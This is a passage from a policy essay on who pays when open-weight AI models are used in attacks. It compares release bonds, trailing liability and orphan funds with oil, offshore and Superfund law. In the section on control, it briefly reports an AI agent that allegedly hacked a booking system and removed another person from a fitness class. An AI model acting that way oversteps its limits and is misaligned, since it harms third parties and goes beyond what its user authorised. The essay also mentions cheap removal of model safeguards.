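Companies also take more risks as they run out of money. In *Down the Tubes*, Ohlrogge (2023) followed about 350 American firms that were subject to water pollution limits and went bankrupt. As bankruptcy approached, they exceeded those limits 50% more often. Serious violations rose by 80%, according to NYU Law's *Better Living Through Bankruptcy*, and compliance recovered after the firms filed. This is probably because shareholders of a failing company have almost nothing left to lose, while the creditors who gain influence in bankruptcy still hope to get their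 money back.

### Clean-up duties in bankruptcy

Bankruptcy usually lets a reorganised company leave old debts behind. In *United States v. Apex Oil* (2009), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a company still had to clean up old contamination after its bankruptcy. Ohlrogge found that companies operating only in those states reduced toxic releases on their own sites by 12% to 30% after the ruling. Many of their lenders added stricter toxic waste conditions to loans.

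The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) explains how the ruling gave lenders a reason to press struggling borrowers to pollute less. Before the ruling, a bankrupt company could escape the clean-up bill, which left more for its creditors. Afterwards, the bill reduced what creditors might receive. The evidence is fairly thin, however. Commenting on research that applied the ruling to more than 700 firms nationwide, Starks pointed out that the ruling binds only courts in the Seventh Circuit, where Ohlrogge had 55 firms to study.

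Canada's Supreme Court gave clean-up duties even more weight in *Orphan Well Association v. Grant Thornton* (2019), usually called Redwater after the bankrupt Alberta oil company in the case. The company's trustee wanted to sell the productive wells and abandon the rest. The Court ruled, five to two, that the trustee had to use the company's assets to meet its clean-up obligations before paying even secured lenders. The majority reasoned that the regulator was enforcing a public duty, not collecting a debt.

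These rulings would do less for the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack. Redwater's wells could still be plugged, but a bankrupt developer can't retrieve copies of its weights. The hospital and the other victims would have claims for money, which normally rank behind those of secured lenders. A legislature could rank the victims' claims first, which would give lenders a reason to ask about a model's safety before lending. This change would have less effect on a developer that raised most of its money by selling shares, since shareholders already come last. It also wouldn't help victims if the company had no assets left.

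### How a decommissioning bond works

A decommissioning bond sets money aside while the company still has it. Before an oil company may operate, it must show the regulator that someone will pay to plug its wells. It can deposit cash or other assets, which it gets back once it has plugged the wells safely. Or it can buy a surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the company goes out of business before plugging them. The insurer can reclaim any payout from the company, so it has good reason to check the company's finances before issuing the bond.

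The annual premium is typically 1% to 2.5% of the bond amount, but it can exceed 10% to 15% for a company with weak finances or a poor safety record. In Texas, a $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells. A sound company would pay about $500 a year for it at 2%, while a risky one would pay $3,750 at 15% and might also have to put up collateral.

Insurance improves safety more when the insurer can observe a company's precautions, because it can then charge less for better ones, which gives the company a reason to take them. If the insurer can't observe them, Boomhower explains, the premium works like a tax on being in the business. It drives out some risky companies but doesn't make those that stay more careful.

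Cash is the safest form of bond for the state, but it ties up money the company could have invested elsewhere. *Environmental bonds and public liability for resource extraction site cleanup* gives a plausible numerical example in which a strict form of security doesn't increase a gas well's combined value to the company and the government.

### What happened in Texas

Texas introduced well bonds in 1991, but it let companies with good compliance records pay a $100 annual "Good Guy Fee" instead. Companies chose the fee at 76% of licence renewals over the next decade. A 2001 law abolished the fee option and required nearly all companies to buy a bond. Each company had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, in a month that depended on when it had first applied.

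In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used these staggered deadlines to separate the effect of the bonds from changes in oil prices and other events. The annual share of companies leaving the industry rose by 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points. Small companies accounted for most of the increase. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 7% of the largest fifth. The smaller 80% of companies also cut their production by about 5% on average once they had bonds.

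Environmental results improved after the law. Departing companies left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% per lease, and blowouts, in which drillers lose control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% per active rig. This part of the study is less certain because it mostly compares periods before and after the law, and something else could have changed at the same time. But Boomhower found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain the improvement.

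These results came from bonds of several thousand dollars per well or less, while a bad blowout can cost tens of millions. A bond far below the worst possible loss can still push out companies that no insurer will back at a reasonable price. In the 2015 version of the study, the companies that left had 42% more violations per well than those that stayed, so the bonds seem to have pushed out many of the right companies. Other operators took over about 88% of the departing companies' leases, and most of the oil production continued.

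### Why many bonds fall short

A bond that improves behaviour may still be too small to pay for the clean-up. Plugging an oil or gas well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that federal bonds covering a company's wells nationwide averaged $671 per well in 2024. Bonds paid for one-sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, the Pulitzer Center (2021) found, and would have covered 18% of the cost of plugging New Mexico's orphan wells. Capital & Main calculates from the states' data that plugging and cleaning up the wells in their ageing oil fields would cost $151.3 billion if the government had to do it.

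Low bonds also make it cheap to pass an old well to a financially weaker company. In the NBER research, which covers hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, owners were 5 percentage points less likely to have plugged an idle well five years after a sale than if it had never been sold. Some governments therefore keep former owners liable.

The federal government is loosening its policy on bonds. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages oil leases on federal land, raised its minimum statewide bond from $25,000 to $500,000 in 2024. It has since extended the compliance deadline to 22 June 2027, in *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds*. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), the bureau proposed returning to the old minimums, which the SBA Office of Advocacy gives as $10,000 per lease or $25,000 per state. Comments closed on 24 August 2026.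 Under the proposal, a company with 100 wells in one state could post a bond worth $250 per well, little more than 1% of the cost of the cheapest typical plugging job. In *Interior Advances Revisions to Oil and Gas Leasing and Waste Prevention Rules*, the government says the change would remove unnecessary barriers and lower energy costs.

A reform in Utah, by contrast, requires companies with more low-producing or at-risk wells to post larger bonds, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

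The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management has also reopened its bonding rules for offshore drilling. The consultancy Opportune (2026) argues that making independent operators post security for 100% of removal costs would be wholly disproportionate because taxpayers have paid so little for offshore clean-ups. But former owners of offshore wells may have to pay when the current owner fails, so the low cost to taxpayers is weak evidence that the bonds are large enough.

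Coal mining offers a clearer warning. Under a practice called self-bonding, federal law lets states accept a financially strong mining company's own promise to restore the land, with no outside insurer. Three large companies that had used self-bonding, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. *Bankruptcy as Bailout* examines how these companies and Patriot Coal used bankruptcy to avoid federal obligations, and argues that many of their methods were illegal. In *Fossil Fuel Risk Bonds*, Talberth and Wysham of the Center for Sustainable Economy call self-bonding inadequate to protect public finances. They campaign for larger bonds, but they are right that a company's promise loses its value when the company becomes insolvent, which is when the state needs to rely on it.

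An AI developer's market value would be an equally poor guarantee. The developer in the running example is worth $5 billion because investors expect future profits. If attackers used its model to cause a disaster, those expectations could collapse before any victim reached court.

Nuclear power shows that advance funding can work. American reactor owners must set aside money to dismantle their plants, usually in trusts they do not control. The regulator's minimum for a large pressurised-water reactor starts at $105 million in 1986 prices and rises with the costs of labour, energy and waste burial. Owners must report on their funds at least every two years. They have decades to save, and many could charge electricity customers for the contributions. The regulator also knows which reactor each trust is for and roughly what the work involves. An AI developer, by contrast, may release a model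 within months of training it, and nobody can inspect the model later to estimate the eventual cost.

### What a release bond would cover

In *A Market Approach to Regulating the Energy Revolution*, Dana and Wiseman (2015) consider bonds and insurance for the certain and uncertain risks of hydraulic fracturing, which cracks underground rock to extract oil and gas. The distinction is useful for AI. Every well eventually needs plugging, so a regulator can estimate the cost and demand a bond for it. A leak that poisons a town's water may never happen, so insurance suits it better, because many companies can share the cost of a rare loss.

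Most of the harm from releasing weights is uncertain. A model may help thousands of businesses and never play a part in a serious attack. A so-called release bond would therefore mostly be compulsory liability insurance, with the money guaranteed to remain available if the developer failed. A true bond could cover a few predictable tasks that would cost millions of dollars rather than billions, such as keeping staff available to help investigators or warning users about a dangerous fault.

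A legislature would also have to decide what triggers payment. A state can claim on a well bond after an inspector finds an unplugged well. If a release bond paid only after a court had held the developer liable, victims would still have to prove which model the attackers used. Paying without that proof would help more victims, but each developer's insurer would then pay for harm done with rivals' models, which would make the arrangement closer to an industry fund than to a bond.

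### Who could price the risk

An insurer pricing a well bond can look up a company's violations and the depth of its wells. For open weights, it would have to estimate a model's marginal risk and how likely criminals are to misuse the model over several years, with hardly any past claims to work from. Many losses could also occur at the same time, because thousands of attackers can use the same model at once.

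The insurer would have to rely on tests before release, such as those that the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear power suggesting that thorough records of safety practices can improve a company's access to insurance. But such records don't show whether the remaining risk is 0.5% or 0.1%.

The result in the worked example depends on whether the insurer can tell the three safety programmes apart. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium for each. Spending more on safety then doesn't lower the company's premium, so the basic programme is again the cheapest choice, however much cover the law requires. Compulsory insurance would still deter some releases by making them expensive, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones safer.

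Insurers can keep watching an oil company after they issue a bond, and can raise the premium if the company becomes careless. An insurer of a closed model could similarly ask the developer for better monitoring or tighter access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take few further precautions, so the insurer has to get the price and conditions right before the release.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses excluding generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and management policies. But in 2025 a company called Armilla began selling specialist policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI tool performs worse than it should. These policies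 protect businesses against failures such as faulty chatbots, which are far easier to price than a stranger's cyberattack with a modified model.

The insurance available is also small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. To cover all the losses from the attack, the developer in the running example would need $5 billion of its own money and $15 billion of insurance, which is 50 times the $300 million reported for OpenAI.

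### When the bond would end

An oil company gets its bond back once it has plugged its wells to the regulator's satisfaction. The developer of a released model can never show that the last copy is gone, so lawmakers would have to decide when to return the bond. They could copy the five-year limit in the ARCH Act, or reduce the bond in stages as newer open models made the old one less useful to attackers. The second option follows the risk more closely, but it has the same flaw as a shifting baseline for marginal risk, since each new model would help to free the previous developer from its bond.

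Annual renewal works for oil wells but would be a serious weakness in cover for released models. If an oil company stops paying for its bond, Texas can refuse to renew its licence to operate. If an AI developer stopped paying in the third year after a release, the regulator could fine it or block its next model, but copies of the released model would remain in use without cover. A failing developer might not care about either penalty. The developer should therefore have to pay for the whole period of cover before it publishes the weights, and the insurer should have no right to cancel.

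At 2% a year, a normal rate for a financially sound oil company, $15 billion of cover would cost $300 million a year. Five years' cover, paid in advance, would cost $1.5 billion, almost a third of what the developer is worth. An insurer would probably charge more for such an uncertain risk, if it offered the cover at all, and few developers would pay that much to release a model for free.

A legislature could require a much smaller bond. A bond of $500 million would cover only 2.5% of the victims' losses in the running example, but the Texas results suggest that even a small bond can remove the companies least able to answer for harm. When small oil producers left, other companies took over most of their leases and kept pumping. But if a university laboratory couldn't afford a bond for its model, a larger company probably wouldn't release the model in its place, and a developer beyond the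 law's reach could still publish a more dangerous one without any bond.

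## Former owners, hosts and modifiers: who else can be made to answer

A release bond protects victims only if a government can make the developer buy one. When the developer is bankrupt, anonymous or based in a country whose courts won't cooperate, victims need someone else who can pay. Offshore oil regulators have a similar problem because large companies often sell ageing platforms to smaller ones that later fail. Several governments respond with trailing liability, which keeps a former owner responsible for the clean-up if later owners can't pay.

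### Former owners in American waters

In US federal waters, everyone who holds an oil lease is jointly and severally liable for removing the wells, platforms and pipelines on it. A company that sells its lease stays liable for whatever stood there at the time of the sale, but not for anything later owners build. BOEM's *Risk Management and Financial Assurance for OCS Lease and Grant Obligations* (2026), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, explains how this works. (The government has since merged the country's two offshore energy bureaus, according to Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026).)

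Suppose company A builds an offshore platform that will cost $40 million to remove, and sells it to company B. B drills a well that will cost $10 million to plug, then sells everything to company C, which goes bankrupt. The government can demand the $40 million from A or the whole $50 million from B. Even a former owner that held only a small share of the lease can owe the full amount, according to King & Spalding's *The Role of Joint Operating Agreements in Managing Boomerang Liabilities*. The sale contract can shift the cost between buyer and seller, but it doesn't release the seller from its duty to the government. Regulators once planned to pursue the most recent owner first, but the bureau that enforces these duties dropped the idea (BSEE, 2023), so it can go straight to A if A has more money.

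More than 30 offshore oil companies have gone bankrupt since 2009. Nine of those bankruptcies left the government with over $183 million in obligations, according to the Center for Biological Diversity (2025), which campaigns for faster clean-ups. That is about 0.5% of BOEM's lower estimate of $35 billion for all offshore clean-up, so former owners seem to have spared taxpayers most of the cost so far.

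But in June 2023 more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue for removal, according to GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, and the government held only about $3.5 billion in bonds. BOEM also says its losses from bankruptcies have grown recently because some failed companies had no earlier owner who could be made to pay.

Fieldwood Energy's bankruptcy put many former owners of its assets at risk. Apache sold its shallow-water Gulf business to Fieldwood in 2013, and Fieldwood took over the duty to clean up, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in Apache's financial filings. Fieldwood then went bankrupt twice in three years. Offshore Engineer's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan* reports that BP thought it might have to spend $340 million on Fieldwood's obligations. In June 2021, the court approved a plan that included settlements with several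 former owners and the government, according to Davis Polk's *Fieldwood Energy emerges from chapter 11 bankruptcy*.

Apache had prepared for this with surety bonds and letters of credit to cover Fieldwood's clean-up costs. When Apache began to draw on money set aside for the work, the insurers behind the bonds sued, so a seller that holds security may still have to go to court to collect it.

Not every seller was so careful. IPAA (2026), a trade group for independent oil producers, says that major companies selling old fields could take a high price, or accept less cash and demand security from the buyer, and that many chose the higher price. IPAA's members have an interest in blaming the sellers, because stricter rules would make the members buy more bonds. But BOEM sees evidence that sellers now ask for bonds or trust accounts at the time of sale. Both accounts could be true if sellers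 learned from the bankruptcies to protect themselves.

A 2024 rule would have required oil companies to provide $6.9 billion of new security. A 2026 proposal from the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) would remove about $6.2 billion of that, partly by excusing a weak company from posting security if a former owner is financially strong. The bureau reasons that security in such cases mainly protects the former owner, which can arrange its own. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore regulation, reports the former owners' objection that current owners could "freely operate on the backs of predecessors and taxpayers". Similarly, if an AI model's original developer always pays, everyone who later modifies or hosts the model has less reason to be careful.

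### Britain and Australia

Under section 29 of Britain's *Petroleum Act 1998*, the government can order companies to submit a plan for dismantling an offshore installation, including an estimate of the cost. It can give this order to the installation's manager, the licence holders, their joint venture partners, other part-owners and associated companies, such as a parent that owns half the shares. Once the government approves the plan, each company that submitted it has a duty to make sure the work is done.

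Section 34 lets the government impose the same duty on almost anyone who has owned, hosted or modified the model at any time since the first section 29 notice. A company that stopped doing so before that notice is exempt. If the required work isn't done, the government can do it and recover the cost.

The Act also protects money set aside for dismantling from other creditors if the company that provided it becomes insolvent. This gives sellers a good reason to ask buyers for a trust fund or letter of credit. It is unclear how much money section 34 has recovered directly, and the threat of a call-back may matter more than actual call-backs. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australia's new offshore oil & gas decommissioning framework* recommends British sale agreements as a model for Australian sellers.

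Australia adopted trailing liability after Northern Oil and Gas Australia, the group that owned the floating oil production vessel Northern Endeavour, went into liquidation in February 2020. The government had to step in to keep the vessel and the oil fields safe, and it couldn't bill an earlier owner. As Kenny and Ferris (2021) explain in *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Amendment (Titles Administration and Other Measures)*, regulators could pursue companies whose titles had expired or been cancelled, but not companies that had sold them.

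The 2021 law lets the government hold any former titleholder responsible for a field, however many times the field has changed hands. It can also pursue related companies and, if the minister decides, others that profited significantly from the field. But the law covers only companies that gave up their title on or after 1 January 2021, a date that JWS's *Fundamental changes for offshore oil & gas* confirms for the final Act. NOGA had bought the fields before then, so the government could not use the law to recover anything from the seller in the case that prompted it, and turned to a levy on the whole industry.

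According to The Maritime Executive's *New Australian Law Makes Offshore Energy Companies Pay for Cleanup*, the responsible minister expected the law to make sellers check their buyers more carefully. The government intends to start with the most recent owner and work backwards through the register of titles, but the law doesn't require this order. Shell warned that this uncertainty could instead encourage irresponsible behaviour, presumably because a careless seller might hope that the regulator would choose someone else.

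### What carries over to model weights

Continuing liability for the first owner is arguably easier to justify when a developer publishes weights than when an oil company sells a platform. The oil company gives up its income from the platform, but the developer keeps its own copy of the model and can go on selling access to it.

The American rule on later additions also suggests a way to divide responsibility. The developer would answer for what the model could do at release, and a modifier for any ability it added. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the simulated network attack that British and American testers ran. If a version without safeguards also reached step 17, the developer would answer for that ability. If further training helped another version reach step 28, the modifier would answer for the improvement. Investigators could compare the released model with the attackers' version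 if they had a copy of it.

Modifiers can make a released model much more capable. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on techniques for improving a model after its main training. Most of these techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer would argue that it shouldn't have to pay for harm resulting from such improvements, but victims could reply that it knew how cheap they were.

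Model weights have no equivalent of an offshore lease's chain of title. A lease has one owner or a few co-owners at a time, and each sale has a date and a named buyer. A developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy, and the people who download them can make more copies without telling anyone, so a register of everyone who had held a copy would be out of date immediately. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models by the time Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

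Even a good register can miss a change of control. NOGA acquired its fields without a change of titleholder, so the Australian titles regulator had little power over the deal. The 2021 law closed this gap by requiring approval when someone acquires or gives up a 20% stake in a titleholder.

Trailing liability would also work in a different order for AI. An oil regulator normally expects the current owner to pay and turns to earlier owners if that owner can't. The last holder of a model used in a cyberattack is the attacker, whom the police may never find, so the developer would often be the first to pay. If the developer had no money, there would be no earlier owner to pursue.

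A developer also can't demand financial security, such as a bond, from most of the people who download its model. An oil seller knows the buyer and can offer a lower price in return for a bond, but a developer that gives weights away has no price to lower and usually doesn't know who downloaded them. Large hosts are the exception. For example, Moonshot's licence requires them to sign a separate agreement, and Moonshot could ask for proof of insurance in it, but victims could already find these companies most easily.

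The British and Australian rules on related companies, which make it harder for a parent company to escape liability through a subsidiary, may be more useful than those on former owners. The ARCH Act is narrower because it treats a parent as a developer only if the parent has day-to-day managerial authority over AI work, and it excludes passive investors. If a cloud company owned 60% of the developer in the running example but left its managers alone, a rule like Britain's could make the cloud company pay, but the ARCH Act probably couldn't.

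Making investors liable would give them a reason to ask about safety before a release. It would also make them less willing to fund developers, an objection that energy lawyers raised in Australia. Limiting liability based on the size of the investor's stake or profit would reduce this effect.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. Anyone who changes an existing model enough can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modifier uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's duties then generally cover only the change it made.

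This threshold excludes almost everyone who removes safeguards. The hypothetical model that fell short of the ARCH Act's threshold took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a modifier would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁴ to qualify. Retraining it on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, one hundred-thousandth of that amount. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few modifiers to qualify.

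A high threshold makes sense for many of the duties. A small business that adapts a model to answer questions about plumbing shouldn't have to do the same paperwork as a major developer. But computation is a poor measure of danger when a change that takes little of it can remove a model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues describe another test, which would cover modifiers who have reason to believe they have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. It would cover a person who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, though courts would have to decide what that person knew and what level of risk is unacceptable.

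Neither test would directly help victims much. Under the AI Act, providers owe their duties to regulators, who can fine them for breaches. Victims would still need to sue under negligence or product liability law, and the modifier may be anonymous or have no money. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm.

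They conclude that governments will probably need to make original developers reduce the risk from later modifications. A developer that keeps its weights private can do this by restricting how customers retrain its model, but an open-weight developer has to do it before release.

### Hosts and cloud companies

Hosts are easier to find than modifiers, and some have far more money than the developers whose models they carry. A repository such as Hugging Face stores model files for people to download. It can check uploads, restrict access and remove a model after a complaint, but it can't see what people do with their copies. A host that instead runs the model for customers has most of the controls that the developer of a closed model has.

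Large cloud companies try to leave the risk with their customers. Microsoft says in its documentation that models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. It makes customers responsible for assessing safety. Such a disclaimer, like an "as is" clause in a licence, wouldn't bind a hospital that someone attacked with the model.

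In July 2026 Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that the White House had considered an executive order on hosting Chinese models the previous year. The order would have let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped the order, along with several other proposed restrictions.

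The reported terms leave unclear whether a "breach" means only that a flaw in the model exposed a customer's data, or also includes an attack that a customer carried out on someone else, which would be a much larger risk. No host could honestly guarantee a model's security in either sense, so the order might have worked as a ban for cautious companies. An executive order also can't normally give victims a new right to sue for damages, so Congress might have had to pass a law before they could benefit.

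The idea could return, but current policy goes against it. In August 2026 the White House adopted a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework covers closed models and expressly doesn't restrict open ones after release. The Commerce Department could still use its powers over foreign technology to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. It used those powers in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A hosting ban would make the models harder to rent, but it wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

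Without new legislation, victims would mostly have to show that a host was negligent. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*) that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their own choices contribute to the harm. A company that kept serving a customer after its logs showed an attack in progress would be in a weak position, much weaker than that of a repository that had never received a complaint about a file. In the United States, the repository could also invoke Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, though it isn't clear whether that protection extends to model weights used in an attack.

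### Developers beyond the court's reach

Hosts matter most when the developer is abroad. To sue Moonshot in the United States, victims would first have to show that an American court had authority over the company. Selling subscriptions to Americans or signing contracts with American hosts would help to show this, but posting a file that anyone anywhere can download might not be enough.

If the victims won, they would still have to collect. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce an American judgment if they are satisfied that American courts would do the same for a Chinese one, and a court in Wuhan did so in 2017. But they can refuse if enforcement would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest, and a court could easily refuse on those grounds to enforce a multibillion-dollar award against a leading AI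 company. France, Italy and some other EU countries have treaties with China, though these allow similar exceptions.

Victims would have a better chance of collecting from assets outside China. If American hosts owed Moonshot fees under their licence agreements, a US court might order them to pay the victims instead. A developer that earned nothing abroad would have no such assets to seize.

American courts can also put pressure on a foreign company by barring it from the American market. Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, sold defective plasterboard that Americans used in their homes. After losing a case, it refused to attend a court hearing about its assets. In 2014 a federal judge in Louisiana barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings again. It returned to court, and in 2019 agreed to pay $248 million to settle homeowners' claims.

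The threat would work less well against a developer that mainly gives its models away. Taishan had to ship plasterboard to American customers, whereas people could go on copying a developer's weights without its help. The threat might work against Moonshot, which also sells access to its models. But a government that banned American hosts from dealing with Moonshot would cut off fees that victims might have seized. Sanctions could also freeze the company's American assets, and victims would then usually need the government's permission to collect from those assets.

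The EU's new product liability directive offers a more direct solution by letting people injured by a defective product claim from the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A European cloud company that sells access to Kimi K3 might count as an importer, though it isn't obvious what importing a downloaded file means. The rule gives importers a reason to choose suppliers carefully and ask them for financial security, much as trailing liability does for sellers of oil platforms. If the attackers had downloaded the weights themselves, there might be no importer to claim from.

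### Control or capability

One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the harm. Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, defends this approach in *Responsibility follows control*. Developers control training, testing and the decision to release. Repositories control how they check uploaded files. Companies that build products decide what data and tools a model can use and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

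The approach works especially well for deployers. Suppose a company connects an open model to its website and lets it delete articles without approval or a backup. If the model deletes the wrong ones, the company could have prevented the damage far more easily than the developer. Axios describes another example from Australia, where a user asked an AI agent to get them into a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The company that built the agent had probably decided how much freedom it had, while the user may not have known it would break in.

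Deployers matter less when criminals download a model and build their own tools, because the criminal is then also the deployer, and no legitimate business stands between the developer and the victim.

The ARCH Act, by contrast, keeps strict liability with the companies that created the dangerous ability and exempts most hosts and deployers. The Future of Life Institute justifies this in the bill by saying that developers use contracts to push liability onto companies with limited ability to test or safeguard the models. That fairly describes a small business using a large developer's model, but it is less convincing for a major cloud company, which can afford to test models and can cut off customers who misuse them.

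Responsibility should depend on what each party controlled when it made its decision. Before release, the developer had complete control of the model and could test it, change it or keep it private. Losing control of the copies afterwards shouldn't excuse a careless release, though people who want to protect open release sometimes use the control argument to excuse the developer. Buytaert accepts that for a sufficiently dangerous model, release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

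The two approaches can also work together, because the ARCH Act leaves other law in place. Victims could hold the developer strictly liable for a catastrophe and still sue a host or deployer for its own negligence. Buytaert compares AI rules with drink-driving rules, which in many American states can make a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later causes harm. A host that ignores clear signs of an attack is much like that bar, and making the developer liable doesn't excuse the host.

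The ARCH Act's exemption is harder to defend when nobody can collect from the developer. Lawmakers could make a commercial host strictly liable for catastrophic harm from a model it runs if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The host could avoid this risk by choosing developers with insurance or assets in the country. Such a rule would favour large domestic developers and might push smaller hosts out of the market, so it should cover only companies that run dangerous models for paying customers. It should not cover repositories that only store files, since they have much less control and earn little from each file.

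In the running example, suppose the developer is abroad with no assets that victims can seize, and the modifier is anonymous. The host that distributed the modified model had received several reports that it was built for hacking, but left it online. A jury finds the host negligent and 20% to blame for the $3 billion of injuries and property damage. In a state that applies joint and several liability, victims could collect the full $3 billion from the host if it had the money. Many states have limited that rule. In a state where each defendant owes only its own share, the host would owe $600 million.

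## Funds for harm that no responsible party can pay for

If the host in the running example owes only its own share, it pays $600 million of the $3 billion that victims could recover, and victims can't collect the other $2.4 billion from anyone. In a Superfund case, lawyers would call that $2.4 billion an orphan share. Governments often cover such gaps in clean-up costs from an orphan fund, which taxpayers or a whole industry pay into.

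### How an orphan fund works

Lawmakers have to choose who pays into a fund and on what basis. Alberta, Canada's main oil province, charges oil and gas companies according to how much clean-up each might leave behind. As the Alberta Energy Regulator's *Orphan Energy Sites* explains, the regulator sets each company's share of the levy by estimating the cost of closing all its sites and dividing that by the industry total. A company with a 1% share would owe about C$1.5 million of the C$154.56 million levy for 2026–27.

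The fund also needs a rule for when it pays. Alberta's fund pays once a company is insolvent, defunct or unable to close its sites safely. The main American programme for orphan wells similarly covers a well when nobody can find the operator or the operator can't plug it. Neither rule requires a court to find anyone at fault, and an inspector can confirm that the well exists.

Few funds can pay for everything at once, so someone has to rank the claims. PolicyRisk's *Orphaned Well Site Plugging, Remediation, and Restoration* summarises a US law that requires the government to consider public health and safety, environmental harm and other effects on the land when ranking wells on federal land. The law also requires the government to look for responsible parties and recover its costs.

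If a fund never sought repayment from the companies responsible, they could keep their profits while the fund paid for the harm. Under the Superfund statute published by GovInfo, money that the government recovers from polluters goes back into the trust fund, along with penalties and punitive damages. Alberta's fund charges solvent part-owners of an orphan site for their share of the work.

### What happened when the Superfund taxes lapsed

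Until 1995, most of Superfund's money came from three taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). Refiners and importers paid 9.7 cents on each barrel of oil. Chemical manufacturers paid between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton on 42 basic chemicals, and importers paid tax on products made from those chemicals. Large companies also paid 0.12% of their taxable income above $2 million, whether or not they handled anything hazardous.

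Congress let the Superfund taxes expire at the end of 1995. The money they had raised ran out in fiscal 2003, and ordinary taxpayers then supplied most of the annual budget. Clean-ups slowed, and GAO reported in 2015 that the number of non-federal sites where contractors finished construction each year had fallen by more than 80% between fiscal 1999 and 2013, though part of the fall was probably because the sites were harder to clean up. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) describes a backlog of dozens of sites waiting for money. The shortage mostly affected orphan sites, because polluters paid directly where EPA could find a solvent one.

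Congress revived the chemical tax in 2021, at double the old rates, and the oil tax in 2022, at 16.4 cents a barrel. EPA announced in 2021 that it could clear the backlog with $3.5 billion from general taxation, before the new taxes had raised anything. According to EPA (2025), it started new clean-up projects at 22 sites in fiscal 2023. A law passed in December 2022 lets EPA spend the tax receipts without yearly approval from Congress.

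The revived taxes brought in about $1.2 billion for fiscal 2024, less than half the forecast. The chemical tax fell furthest short, raising $473 million instead of the nearly $1.7 billion expected. Some of the money has replaced other funding. The White House then proposed cutting Superfund's ordinary appropriation by 47% for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency FY2026 President’s Budget Request*.

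Critics of the taxes object that companies pay them even if they have never spilled anything, and that a polluter can end up paying both the tax and its own clean-up bill. Supporters answer that chemical and oil companies are the most likely to pollute in the future, and that some will be bankrupt by the time anyone discovers the damage.

### Paying for orphan wells

The infrastructure law that revived the chemical tax also provided $4.677 billion in federal money for orphan oil and gas wells. The government had distributed about $1.85 billion of that by the end of September 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program Annual Report to Congress* (2025). By June 2025, states had used their grants to plug 10,257 wells.

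The same report counts more than 141,000 documented orphan wells on state and private land and estimates that another 250,000 to 740,000 are undocumented. The National Academies' *Technologies and Practices for Plugging and Remediating Orphan Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) uses an older estimate of just under 118,000. A charity that plugs wells puts the average cost at about $150,000 per well, according to S&P Global's *US releases more funding to tackle growing inventory* (2026). At that price the whole $4.677 billion would plug about 31,000 wells, far fewer than either count.

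Companies also keep abandoning wells. Ohio added 921 orphaned wells to its list in 2025 and plugged 480. Texas had a record 12,345 in May 2026, about 1,300 more than in late 2025. The federal programme included $700 million to help states improve their plugging standards and programmes, but as of June 2026 the government had not offered those grants. A fund that pays to plug old wells has no prospect of finishing unless the rules that let companies abandon wells also change.

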